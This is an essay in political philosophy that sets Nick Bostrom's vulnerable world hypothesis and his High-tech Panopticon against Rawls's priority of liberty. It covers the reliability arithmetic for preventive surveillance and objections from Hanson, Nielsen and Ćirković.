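# Preventive Surveillance, the Vulnerable World Hypothesis and the Priority of Liberty

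## What preventive surveillance and the priority of liberty mean

Preventive surveillance is monitoring meant to stop a harmful act before it happens, such as airport staff scanning every bag or police following a suspected bomb-maker. The priority of liberty is a rule of justice that the American philosopher John Rawls (1999) defined in *A Theory of Justice*. Under this rule, a state may limit certain basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and of conscience, only for the sake of basic liberty itself, not to make people richer or better off in general.

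Preventive surveillance and the priority of liberty conflict in a case from biology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that do-it-yourself laboratory tools improve until anyone with basic training in biology can kill millions of people. The threat of prison would deter almost everyone, but not what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. If one person in a million belongs to this group, a country of 60 million has 60 of them. Nobody knows beforehand who they are, and catching one after an attack would be too late to save the victims. The case raises the question of whether a liberal state may monitor everyone all the time to find them.

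Bostrom argues that we may be able to survive some technologies only with roughly this kind of monitoring, though he leaves open whether its benefits would outweigh its harms. Strict liberals hold that basic liberties cannot be given up for security, while conditional liberals hold that liberty depends on survival and loses its priority when survival is in doubt. Other critics worry mainly that a tyrant could take over the surveillance system, and some of them look for monitoring with built-in limits or for defences that don't require mass monitoring.

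### Rawls's two principles

Rawls first published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971 as an alternative to utilitarianism, the doctrine that institutions should produce the greatest total or average satisfaction. He thought utilitarianism was a weak basis for rights because it protects a person's liberty only as long as doing so produces the most satisfaction. Near the start of the book, he wrote that every person has an inviolability that "even the welfare of society as a whole cannot override".

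To work out which principles would protect people in this way, Rawls used a thought experiment called the original position. A group of people must agree on principles for the main institutions of their society, including its constitution, laws and economy. Each wants to do as well as possible, but they choose behind a "veil of ignorance", so nobody knows their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and how societies work. Someone who doesn't know whether they belong to the majority church has little reason to propose that it should govern. Rawls considers the agreement fair because nobody can rig it.

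Rawls compared the reasoning of these people to a cautious rule of choice called maximin, which tells a chooser to look at the worst result of each option and take the option whose worst result is best. In his worked example, one decision might win $1,400 but might also lose $800, while another wins at most $800 and never less than $500. Maximin picks the safer one. Rawls admitted that this is a poor rule for most decisions. It makes sense, he thought, when the chooser cannot estimate the odds, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and faces some outcomes that one can hardly accept. He argued that the original position has all of these features to a high degree. (For the case of the home-made plague the rule gives less help than one might hope, since a massacre and a police state are both outcomes that one can hardly accept.)

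Rawls argued that people in the original position would agree on two principles. The first, as worded in his later lecture *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), gives each person an equal right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties" that is compatible with a similar scheme for everyone else. The second allows inequalities of wealth and position only if the better positions are open to all under fair equality of opportunity and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged.

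Rawls replaced "most extensive", the phrase he had used in *A Theory of Justice*, with "fully adequate" after the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart criticized his account of liberty. He explained that there is no coherent quantity of liberty for a society to maximize. So on Rawls's terms, nobody can defend a surveillance law simply by showing that it protects more liberty than it takes away.

"Basic liberties" means the items on a list. Rawls gave no priority to liberty as such, and a driver who resents the speed limit cannot appeal to the first principle. Putting the book and the lecture together, the list runs:

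- political liberty, meaning the right to vote and to hold public office
- freedom of speech, assembly and association
- liberty of conscience and freedom of thought
- the liberty and integrity of the person, which slavery, assault and psychological oppression violate, as does the denial of free movement or choice of occupation
- the right to hold personal property
- freedom from arbitrary arrest and seizure, and the other protections of the rule of law

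Rawls's list of basic liberties does not include the right to own factories or mines, or unlimited freedom of contract. He kept the list short because he thought every addition risked weakening the protection of the most essential liberties. To decide what belonged on it, he asked what people need to develop and use two capacities over a whole life. One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, a view of what makes a life worth living.

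### What comes first, and under what conditions

Rawls ranked the first principle above the second in what he called lexical order, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. A government must satisfy the first principle before it turns to the second, and success with the second cannot make up for failure with the first. In *A Critique of Rawls's Arguments for the Lexical Priority of Liberties*, John Davenport (1996) rejects the absolute form of this ranking, but he points out that without Rawls's priority rules the two principles become a single, looser principle, permitting any inequality that benefits the least favoured. People could then give up some of their political rights in return for enough money.

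The examples in the 1981 lecture show how strict the ranking is. A government may not take the vote from a social group on the ground that the group uses it to block policies needed for economic growth. A government at war also may not run a discriminatory draft on the ground that it is the least disruptive way to raise an army. Rawls added that the rule holds even when the people who would lose the liberty are the same people who would share the gain.

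None of the basic liberties is absolute, however. They conflict with one another, and a state may limit one to protect another, much as the chair of a meeting limits when people speak so that everybody can be heard. Preventing mass death cannot justify limiting a basic liberty if it counts only as a gain in general welfare, however large. It is at least the right kind of reason if it counts as protecting the basic liberties of the people who would otherwise die, starting with the integrity of their persons.

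Rawls also held that the priority of liberty applies only under reasonably favourable conditions, meaning social circumstances in which people can establish and fully exercise the basic liberties if they have the political will. These circumstances depend on a society's culture, traditions, skill in running institutions and level of economic advance, which need not be especially high. He thought it evident that the United States met this standard in 1981, but said that whether Americans had the political will was a separate question.

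Where conditions fall short, a society may limit some of these liberties, but only as far as necessary to reach the point where the limits are no longer justified. Limits on some liberties are harder to justify than limits on others. Rawls allowed that unequal voting rights might conceivably have been acceptable in the eighteenth century, but he denied that serfdom, slavery or religious intolerance had been.

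All of this concerns poverty and weak institutions. The proviso's implications are much less clear for a rich, well-run democracy in which a student can create a plague. Such a country has everything that Rawls named, yet it may still be unable to keep its citizens alive by ordinary means. His list of conditions ends with "no doubt by other things as well", which could be read to include physical danger, but he gave no guidance on it. The philosophers Porter and Gibbons observe in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* that Rawls nowhere discussed existential risk, and they describe the circumstances in which his principles operate as roughly those of relative affluence.

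The ranking also rests on an assumption that the plague case breaks more plainly. Rawls began with what he called ideal theory, which supposes that everyone is generally willing to comply with the principles of justice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, this idealizes away both crime and aggressive war. Such a society has no apocalyptic residual. Rawls conceded that the people in the original position did not choose the ranking with injustice in mind, and that it may no longer hold where injustice already exists. But he thought it should still guide a society in such cases by showing which wrongs are the most urgent to remove.

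### Three distinctions about surveillance

The word "surveillance" covers practices that a liberal might judge very differently, and the differences run along at least three lines.

Preventive surveillance differs from ordinary investigation partly in its timing. A detective who pulls phone records after a murder is looking for a culprit, and the prospect of getting caught deters some people from killing. Preventive surveillance has a harder task, because it must recognize a crime that nobody has yet committed. Bostrom notes that whether this is possible depends on how long an attack takes to carry out, how visible the steps are, and whether they look different from innocent activity. For many harms, surveillance after the fact is enough. Greenhouse gases take time to build up, so a state can find and punish polluters afterwards, and it can tolerate a few who escape detection. But if someone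 who isn't deterred by punishment has a weapon that can kill millions in a single use, the state has to stop them before they use it.

Preventive surveillance can also be either ubiquitous or targeted. Ubiquitous surveillance covers the whole population continuously and without prior suspicion. Bostrom's imagined "High-tech Panopticon", in which each citizen wears a networked camera and microphone, is the extreme version. Targeted monitoring covers particular materials, machines, facilities or suspected persons. In biology it could mean checking the backgrounds of staff at certain laboratories, checking the identities of customers who buy supplies, and requiring people to order DNA from a few closely monitored companies instead of buying their own synthesis machines. Targeted monitoring leaves most of the population alone, but it works only if a dangerous project has to involve something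 or someone being monitored. It would fail in a fictional world Bostrom describes, where anybody can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, because no particular material or facility would be worth guarding.

A state could build the capacity to watch everyone without using it. Bostrom takes this option seriously because a reliable system would take many years to build, while an attack might come with only days or even hours of warning. He also grants that a system on standby has some of the dangers of one in use. He calls the standby system "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning a surveillance capacity that a ruler could immediately use for total control.

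A single surveillance system can fall on both sides of these distinctions. Bostrom quotes a passage about compulsory cameras in people's homes that officials may activate only with a warrant. The capacity for surveillance is ubiquitous but its use is targeted, and the police might switch on a camera to stop a crime or to investigate one. It is therefore accurate to say both that this government has put a camera in every home and that it watches only suspects.

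### Privacy and the list

Rawls does not list privacy separately among the basic liberties, and he wrote little about it. But several of the liberties he does list are hard to exercise without privacy.

Preventive surveillance threatens the right to personal property, which Rawls described as a right to hold and have exclusive use of one's things. He included it because people need some material basis for independence and self-respect, and a government microphone in someone's home weakens both. It also threatens liberty of conscience, which is probably more important. In Rawls's theory, this liberty lets people form and revise a conception of the good, and someone who has begun to doubt her family's faith may want to read and talk about it privately for a long time. Bostrom grants that people who think everything they do is on record may become guarded and blandly conventional. Surveillance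 threatens the political liberties too. Rawls agreed with the legal scholar Vincent Blasi that free speech and a free press matter partly as a check on government misconduct. Surveillance can weaken that check, because an official who can see which of his staff have called a newspaper can find the source before the story appears.

Rawls set a precedent for this kind of protection when he called the integrity of the person and the rule of law "supporting" liberties, without which the other liberties are not secure. More generally, he held that a liberty's weight depends on how necessary it is, directly or as a protection, to exercising the two capacities. If privacy gets its weight in this way, some invasions of it will count much more than others. A microphone at a prayer meeting or a party branch reveals a great deal about people's religion or politics, while a register of who owns a DNA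 synthesizer reveals little. The people in the room will also talk differently if they suspect the microphone is there.

The derivation may not capture everything that people value in privacy. T. R. Edward quotes Hart, who thought it would be "extraordinary" if Rawls's principles excluded laws against libel or against publications that grossly infringe privacy. Such laws limit speech, and the harm they prevent does not look like a loss of liberty. Rawls held that the law may punish defamation of a private person because it contributes nothing to public debate about the justice of society and is also a private wrong. Presumably he could have said the same about publishing a stranger's medical records.

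That answer helps little with secret state surveillance, where often nobody publishes anything and the person being watched never finds out. She may go on voting, praying and speaking exactly as before, so it is hard to tell from the list alone whether she has lost a basic liberty.

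## Bostrom's case: some technologies may be survivable only under constant monitoring

The home-made plague is one example in a more general argument. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been some shade of grey. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks this is luck and owes little to careful policy.

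His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself.
2. Stopping technological development altogether is neither realistic nor desirable.
3. Changing people's motives, keeping knowledge secret, restricting materials, deterring attackers and taking more care would each protect against some of these technologies, but none is a general solution.
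4. Two capacities together would protect against most of them: policing that can stop almost any individual, and global governance that can bind states.
5. Nobody could build these capacities quickly, and the danger may come with little warning.
6. So there is a reason to build them in advance, and the reason is stronger the more probable step 1 is.

Bostrom doesn't number his steps, and he doesn't assert the first one.

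### Easy nukes and the exact hypothesis

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb based on the idea turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had required only sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

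Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could not have persuaded other physicists to stay quiet without telling them why. Even if he had convinced the US government to close every physics department, the expelled students would have wondered what the secret was, and some would have worked it out. The government could then have tried to confiscate glass and batteries, probably after a few cities had been destroyed. In the story's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity, under constant police raids, and the authorities execute anyone they find with banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can build a bomb.

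The story is about luck, because nobody chose for fissile material to be hard to make. The physicist Michael Nielsen calculates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion is worth only about $50,000 at the wholesale price of electricity. So energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive, and before the 1940s it was far from obvious that they would require an enormous industrial project.

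The vulnerable world hypothesis generalizes from this. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will sooner or later gain capabilities that would very probably devastate civilization, unless the world has moved far enough away from a state called the semi-anarchic default condition. Bostrom defines that condition by three features, all of which he finds in the present world:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
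- There is limited capacity for global governance, so no mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Many actors have widely differing motives. Many of them pursue money, power or status, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent that lasts over a decade. In a population of 8 billion, 15 per cent is 1.2 billion people. That percentage is more than double the share of the world's population killed by both world wars and the 1918 influenza combined. The Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less, and the world economy recovered most of that loss within a few years.

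Bostrom set the bar below human extinction, though he also mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets it there. He wanted to know when a disaster would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government, and he thought one well short of extinction would be. The argument therefore doesn't depend on caring about people in the far future.

### Four ways to be vulnerable

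Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, and the case for surveillance is much stronger for one type than for the others.

In a Type-1 vulnerability, mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will probably cause it. Easy nukes are the standard example. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage one success does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

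In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, have an incentive to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, strategists widely believed that neither superpower could destroy the other's missile submarines in a first attack, so whoever struck first could expect retaliation. Bostrom notes that the strategists may have been wrong, because a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that for a time the US knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were. If submarines had clearly been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that fired first would have fared fairly well, and each side would have known that the other knew this.

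Type-2b vulnerabilities involve a great many people who each do a little damage. In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than in reality, and ordinary driving and farming heat the planet by 15 or 20 degrees. The motive need not be strong. Bostrom guesses that half of humanity might take part in something ruinous to save less than 1 per cent of their income.

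Type-0 covers accidents, where even well-coordinated people would go ahead because they misjudged the risk. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute nothing.

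Ubiquitous surveillance is central only to Type-1. A state can usually deal with polluters after the fact, although Bostrom thinks some Type-2b cases, such as a criminal enterprise that grows by forcing people to join, might need much closer monitoring. For Type-2a, he suspects that stronger domestic control could even make things worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their populations. Watching citizens would not have revealed the mistake about lithium. A liberal resisting the Panopticon can therefore focus on whether a Type-1 technology is likely and whether anything else could contain it.

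### The argument by elimination

The definition of the hypothesis suggests two ways out. Development could stop or, failing that, the world could leave the semi-anarchic condition by changing any of its three features: motives, policing or governance. Bostrom also considers several narrower countermeasures.

Bostrom quickly dismisses a general halt to technology. It would require nearly ending invention everywhere, and he thinks the resulting stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers selective restraint. For instance, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because cheaper nuclear power isn't worth an easier route to the bomb. He also favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. But this mainly gives people more time, and it doesn't solve cases where protection is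 much harder to develop than destruction, or where destruction keeps the advantage permanently.

Changing people's motives reduces the risk less than one might expect. Suppose nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization with some future weapon. The number could be anywhere from one to many thousands, and each order of magnitude seems about equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", lowers it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude, since the base-10 logarithm of 2 is about 0.3. If the uncertainty spans three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual averts disaster in about 5 to 10 per cent of cases, which is the range Bostrom gives. If a single attacker is enough, the residual would have to fall to zero.

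Secrecy fails because other people can rediscover what one person hides, and because anyone who knows a secret can publish it, so a leak approaches certainty as more people learn the secret. In the late 1970s an American magazine, *The Progressive*, published secrets about the hydrogen bomb although the Department of Energy had gone to court to stop it. The article's writer believed secrecy was protecting the nuclear establishment from scrutiny.

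Restricting materials works well when the dangerous ingredient is rare, as plutonium is, but not when the ingredients are already everywhere. Deterrence, by definition, doesn't work on the apocalyptic residual. More careful risk assessment helps only if it leads someone to take another measure, and one cautious laboratory achieves little if ten others rush ahead.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance, and some cases need both. If one person with a pathogen can start a pandemic that kills billions, every state has to control what happens on its territory, and some may not want to.

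This argument depends heavily on the word "general". Bostrom rejects each alternative because it doesn't cover every kind of case, but he mostly tests them one at a time, and a society could adopt all of them at once. If access controls kept the weapon from 99 in 100 would-be attackers, and ordinary policing caught 90 in 100 of the rest, only one in a thousand would get through. His own pair of remedies doesn't cover every case either, since he claims only that it would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. He could reply that the partial measures may all fail together. In the easy-nukes world, the method is public, the ingredients are easy to get and the attacker doesn't fear prison, so even the combined alternatives would give little protection. The strength of this reply depends on how likely such a world is compared with one in which the dangerous project still needs something scarce.

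### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates what "extremely effective" policing might look like. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the video and sound in real time, including the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and listens. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles.

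The system's software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until they are needed for an investigation. People and software check the officers for abuse. In a variation, the software sends an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten think it deserves a closer look. Encrypting one's messages would not keep them private, because the camera would record the screen.

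Bostrom suggests that if the tag cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For the roughly 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That was about 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion) and about 0.8 per cent at purchasing power parity (a little over $130 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. The claim therefore holds only on the second measure, but the difference matters little because $140 is a supposition about future prices. The distribution of the cost matters more. In a country that produces $1,000 per person a year, $140 is 14 per cent of national output. If every country must be monitored, others would have to pay for those that cannot afford it.

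He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money by nearly eliminating many forms of crime. That saving comes from using the tags against ordinary offences, a much wider purpose than stopping mass murder.

Bostrom writes that after easy nukes had ruined a few great cities, there would probably be strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. He is predicting public opinion and doesn't endorse the policy. In a country of 60 million with 60 plotters, that ratio would mean 6,000 innocent prisoners. Keeping to it would require a very accurate test, because a test that caught all 60 plotters could wrongly pick out only one innocent person in 10,000. If it wrongly picked out one in a hundred, 600,000 innocent people would be jailed. In his notes, Bostrom mentions milder policies, such as barring people under only weak suspicion from dangerous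 equipment or putting tags only on people who cause particular concern.

### How reliable the monitoring would have to be

If one person in a million is undeterrable, there are about 8,000 such people among 8 billion. On the pessimistic assumption that all of them have the means to attack and each tries once, a system that intercepts 99.9 per cent of attempts would let about eight through. The chance that it would stop all 8,000 is about 0.03 per cent.

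To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt, the system would need a success rate *p* such that *p* multiplied by itself 8,000 times equals 0.99. That gives 99.99987 per cent, or roughly one miss in 800,000 attempts. (This assumes that each failure is independent of the others. In practice, attackers might copy a method that worked.)

The requirement is so extreme because a single success is assumed to be fatal. It falls quickly as weapons become less destructive. The table shows what would be needed to keep the expected death toll from 8,000 attempts below Bostrom's threshold of 1.2 billion.

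| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed to reach the threshold | Interception needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,200 | more than 85 per cent |
| 10 million | 120 | more than 98.5 per cent |
| 100 million | 12 | more than 99.85 per cent |
| 1.2 billion or more | 1 | about 99.9999 per cent, for a 99 per cent chance of no success |

The first row shows that the policing needed if almost anyone could destroy a city is very different from the policing needed if almost anyone could destroy the world. But staying just under the threshold would not be a success, because over a billion people could still die.

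The number of attempts matters just as much. If only one in a hundred of the 8,000 had the skill and materials to try, there would be 80 attempts, and 99.99 per cent interception would be enough for a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. This is encouraging for targeted monitoring, which reduces the number of people who can make an attempt. If 8,000 people tried every year for fifty years, the system could afford only one miss in about 40 million. That is a problem for the Panopticon, because no police force or software is known to be that reliable, and Bostrom's argument requires this reliability for as long as the vulnerability lasts.

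### Why the system would have to come first

Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build a surveillance system if they waited until a dangerous technology appeared. For example, a leading laboratory might publish an article, and a week later a blogger looking for traffic might explain how anyone could use the result to kill millions. A government that started designing its surveillance system then would be too late.

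International agreement would be slower still. The superpowers knew for decades that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet they managed only limited disarmament, and Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons. He adds that the time available might even be negative, if people deny the danger until it is too late or if governments cannot explain it publicly without teaching people how to cause it.

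Bostrom partly acknowledges that it would be difficult to win support for such a system in time. He expects overwhelming public support for a Panopticon after several cities have burned, and he says that without such evidence the will to act may never appear. So the system has to exist before the danger is visible, but voters would have reason to demand it only afterwards. A government that built it in time would have to let surveillance expand gradually, persuade people of a danger they could not see, or act without asking them. None of these is easy to reconcile with democratic consent. Bostrom's standby system, built early but left mostly unused, would reduce the harm of surveillance but would not remove this problem.

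### What Bostrom claims and what he leaves open

Two passages are especially hard for a liberal to accept. In the first, Bostrom supposes that a single malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, and that a state still refuses to monitor its citizens because it values personal freedom too highly or because its constitution protects privacy. He calls such a state "a delinquent member of the international community" and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if its institutions otherwise work admirably. On this view, a country's bill of rights can endanger its neighbours. The state would be delinquent for failing to prevent malicious use, whatever its reasons, so it could avoid the charge by using other mechanisms that prevent such use with nearly perfect reliability.

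In the second passage, Bostrom says that the capacity his argument supports need not be able to stabilize the world "using only fully legitimate means". As far as the hypothesis goes, it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks a requirement of legitimacy, however attractive, doesn't follow from worrying about black balls. For Rawls, though, the main question about an arrangement is whether free and equal people could agree to it, so Bostrom's argument sets aside the question a liberal would ask first.

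Bostrom's conclusions are weaker than these passages suggest. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the argument gives a *pro tanto* reason for surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. He offers no overall verdict and says almost nothing about the drawbacks, on the ground that people already know them well. The argument supports the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, but it does not justify a government's monitoring of dissidents. He suggests starting with targeted monitoring in the riskiest fields, such as biology.

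His later remarks are, if anything, more hesitant. In *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)*, an August 2024 episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that he had chosen the name "freedom tag" to emphasize how Orwellian the device was, and that some people had accused him of advocating it anyway. He said his gut sympathies were with "the punks" who defy the state bureaucracy, but that on reflection he didn't know what would make the future go best. Asked for a good version of a fully monitored world, he described a village where everyone knows everyone else's record and a swindler cannot simply move on to the next victim.

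In the same conversation, Bostrom said that the most likely black ball was something made possible by intermediate levels of AI, such as a tool for designing biological weapons. He also listed AI surveillance and automated propaganda among the most likely candidates, so the surveillance that might protect against a black ball could itself be one.

In Gulan Media's *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (2026), an interviewer later asked Bostrom whether humanity already lives in a vulnerable world. He answered that AI and biotechnology were "still at least a little bit off" from that stage. If he is right and a reliable monitoring system takes many years to build, it may not be ready in time.

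### Objections to the elimination

One objection to Bostrom's argument is that destruction may not be getting easier. The economist Robin Hanson raised it in November 2018, after Bostrom had released the paper but before a journal had published it. In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson wrote that many people in technology believed small groups were becoming more dangerous, through guns, germs, aircraft or hacking, but that he had yet to see a data series showing this for any of them. He also quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found that nuclear weapons and the AK-47 had about the same theoretical lethality per dollar. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

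This is good evidence against a steady slide into danger but weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which is what the urn represents. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff of the US armed forces, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. A chart of explosive power up to 1944 would have supported him. The example doesn't fully answer Hanson, though, because the bomb took an enormous state project to build. No sudden leap in destructive power has put such power in the hands of individuals.

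Nielsen calls the optimistic alternative the "Friendly World Hypothesis". Roughly, this is the view that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its extinction near-inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He thinks people's views about technology often depend on whether they assume a friendly or a vulnerable world. He assumed a friendly one for most of his life, but the vulnerable world hypothesis has made him doubt that open, aggressive scientific research should continue forever.

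Hanson also objects that, as the legal saying goes, bad cases make bad law. Policies designed around extreme and unlikely scenarios may go wrong, and in other extreme scenarios too much government causes the disaster. Bostrom could agree, since he doesn't claim to have weighed the two kinds of scenario against each other. But his conclusion is a *pro tanto* reason drawn from one set of remote possibilities, and it gives a government little guidance until someone has examined the opposite set with the same care.

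Others hope that defensive technology will arrive in time. This is an objection to step 1, because a technology that people can cheaply defend against doesn't make devastation extremely likely. The blogger nescio13 (2026), in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future*, quotes Nielsen's comparison with fire, which societies manage through building materials, surveillance and institutions rather than by making matches safe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defence, because it would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Bostrom applies the same demanding standard to every alternative to surveillance.

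The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks the elimination left out two options, which he presents as additions to Bostrom's framework. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that the urn makes invention look far more random than it is. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map the "tech tree" in advance, find the dangerous branches and leave them alone. He compares this to car repair. Someone who knows nothing about engines might conclude that the only options are to buy a new car or monitor every part continuously, whereas a mechanic knows which parts tend to fail.

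Bostrom does modify the urn in this direction, by imagining that the balls' textures give some clue to their colour. The bigger problem is that the map would list the easiest ways to destroy civilization, and its makers would have to keep it from the people who would want it most. Someone would also have to enforce it, since knowing where a black ball lies doesn't stop someone else from drawing it. Ćirković concedes that mapping could count as a form of the risk assessment that Bostrom already discusses. The map would still be useful, because if it showed that every dangerous branch needed some rare material or machine, the case for watching everyone would be much weaker.

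Ćirković also proposes studying the apocalyptic residual and shrinking it. Bostrom treats this group almost as a constant, but Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism made a significant fraction of its members what they are. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. If real people respond in anything like this way, a surveillance state could produce some of the attackers it exists to catch.

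The evidence for this is thin. Ćirković relies on the novel and on general scholarship about totalitarian ideology, and he gives no estimate of how many people such regimes have radicalized in this way. Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning also limits the effect. If halving the residual reduces Type-1 risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, doubling it should add only about as much. A tenfold increase would be more serious, adding disaster in perhaps a sixth to a third of cases. Oppression would have to create a great many new enemies of humanity before it cancelled the benefit of a system that stopped nearly all of them. If the system stopped only 90 per cent, a tenfold rise in attempts would be enough, because as many attacks would then succeed as with no system at all.

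## The strict liberal view: security cannot buy basic liberties

Bostrom's argument and most of the objections to it concern how many people want to destroy civilization, how often a monitoring system would stop them, and how likely a black ball is. A strict liberal can accept all of Bostrom's numbers and still reject the Panopticon, because on this view a government may not take a basic liberty from its citizens in exchange for safety, even if people would be better off on average.

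The view comes mainly from Rawls, whose writings on religious toleration and political speech contain tests for when a state may limit a liberty. He devised them for cases involving heretics, socialists and wartime dissidents, so they have to be extended somewhat to cover a freedom tag.

### Why a liberal would refuse the trade

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls argued that people in the original position would refuse to gamble with their liberty of conscience. They don't know which religion or moral outlook they hold, or whether most of their society shares it. Even if each of them would probably turn out to belong to the majority, agreeing to let the dominant religion suppress the others would be a gamble, and Rawls thought anyone who took it would show that they did not take their convictions seriously.

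A utilitarian might answer that persecution never increases total satisfaction, so a proper calculation would protect minorities anyway. Rawls replied that in that case people might as well guarantee the liberty outright. They would lose nothing by doing so, and without the guarantee they could lose a great deal if the calculation turned out to be less clear than the utilitarian thought. The calculation for the Panopticon is very unclear because it depends on the chance that somebody invents a certain kind of weapon, how many people would use it, and how every government that inherits the system would behave.

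The argument is weaker for surveillance in one respect, though. A society that guarantees freedom from surveillance might give up its best chance of surviving, whereas guaranteeing religious freedom gives up nothing that Rawls thought a society should want. The uncertainty therefore counts both for and against guaranteeing freedom from surveillance.

Rawls drew another reason from American history in his 1981 lecture. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld a ten-year prison sentence for Eugene Debs, who had run for president four times as a socialist. Debs had said in a speech that the master class had declared the war for its own ends and that workers had everything to lose by it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the speech was intended and likely to obstruct recruiting. Rawls commented that we too easily see political doctrines as dangerous when we reject them. If a government may limit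 liberty whenever it perceives enough danger, the protection of liberty depends on how accurately the government judges danger.

A strict liberal can add that free institutions are a safety measure. In a 1927 opinion that Rawls admired, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that when there is time to answer a dangerous idea through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". A similar argument applies to dangerous technology, since a technician who thinks a state laboratory is mishandling a pathogen needs to be able to tell a journalist without the director finding out.

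### Regulating a liberty and restricting it

A state may still regulate the basic liberties. Rawls distinguished between regulating a liberty and restricting it. If two groups want the same public square at the same hour, a council regulates their speech by giving them different hours, but restricts speech if it bans one group because of its doctrine. Regulation doesn't infringe the priority of liberty, since without some rules of this kind nobody could make much use of the square.

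Regulation has a limit, which Rawls called the "central range of application" of each liberty. This is the part that people need in order to develop and use their two capacities, the sense of justice and the capacity for a conception of the good. For political speech, what matters is that citizens can freely judge whether their institutions and policies are just. Rawls didn't define this range in general terms. He looked for fixed points in constitutional history and found three:

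- There is no crime of seditious libel, so nobody can be guilty of defaming the government.
- The state does not block publications in advance, except in special cases.
- The law fully protects people who advocate revolutionary and subversive doctrines.

An advocate of surveillance could find some support in this account. Rawls wrote that states must regulate the basic liberties partly to adapt them to "certain social conditions necessary for their enduring exercise". If civilization cannot last without monitoring, monitoring might look like a regulation that lets people keep their liberties. But Rawls would have to answer that even a necessary regulation should leave the central range of these liberties intact as far as possible, so a law that ended private conversation would need some other defence.

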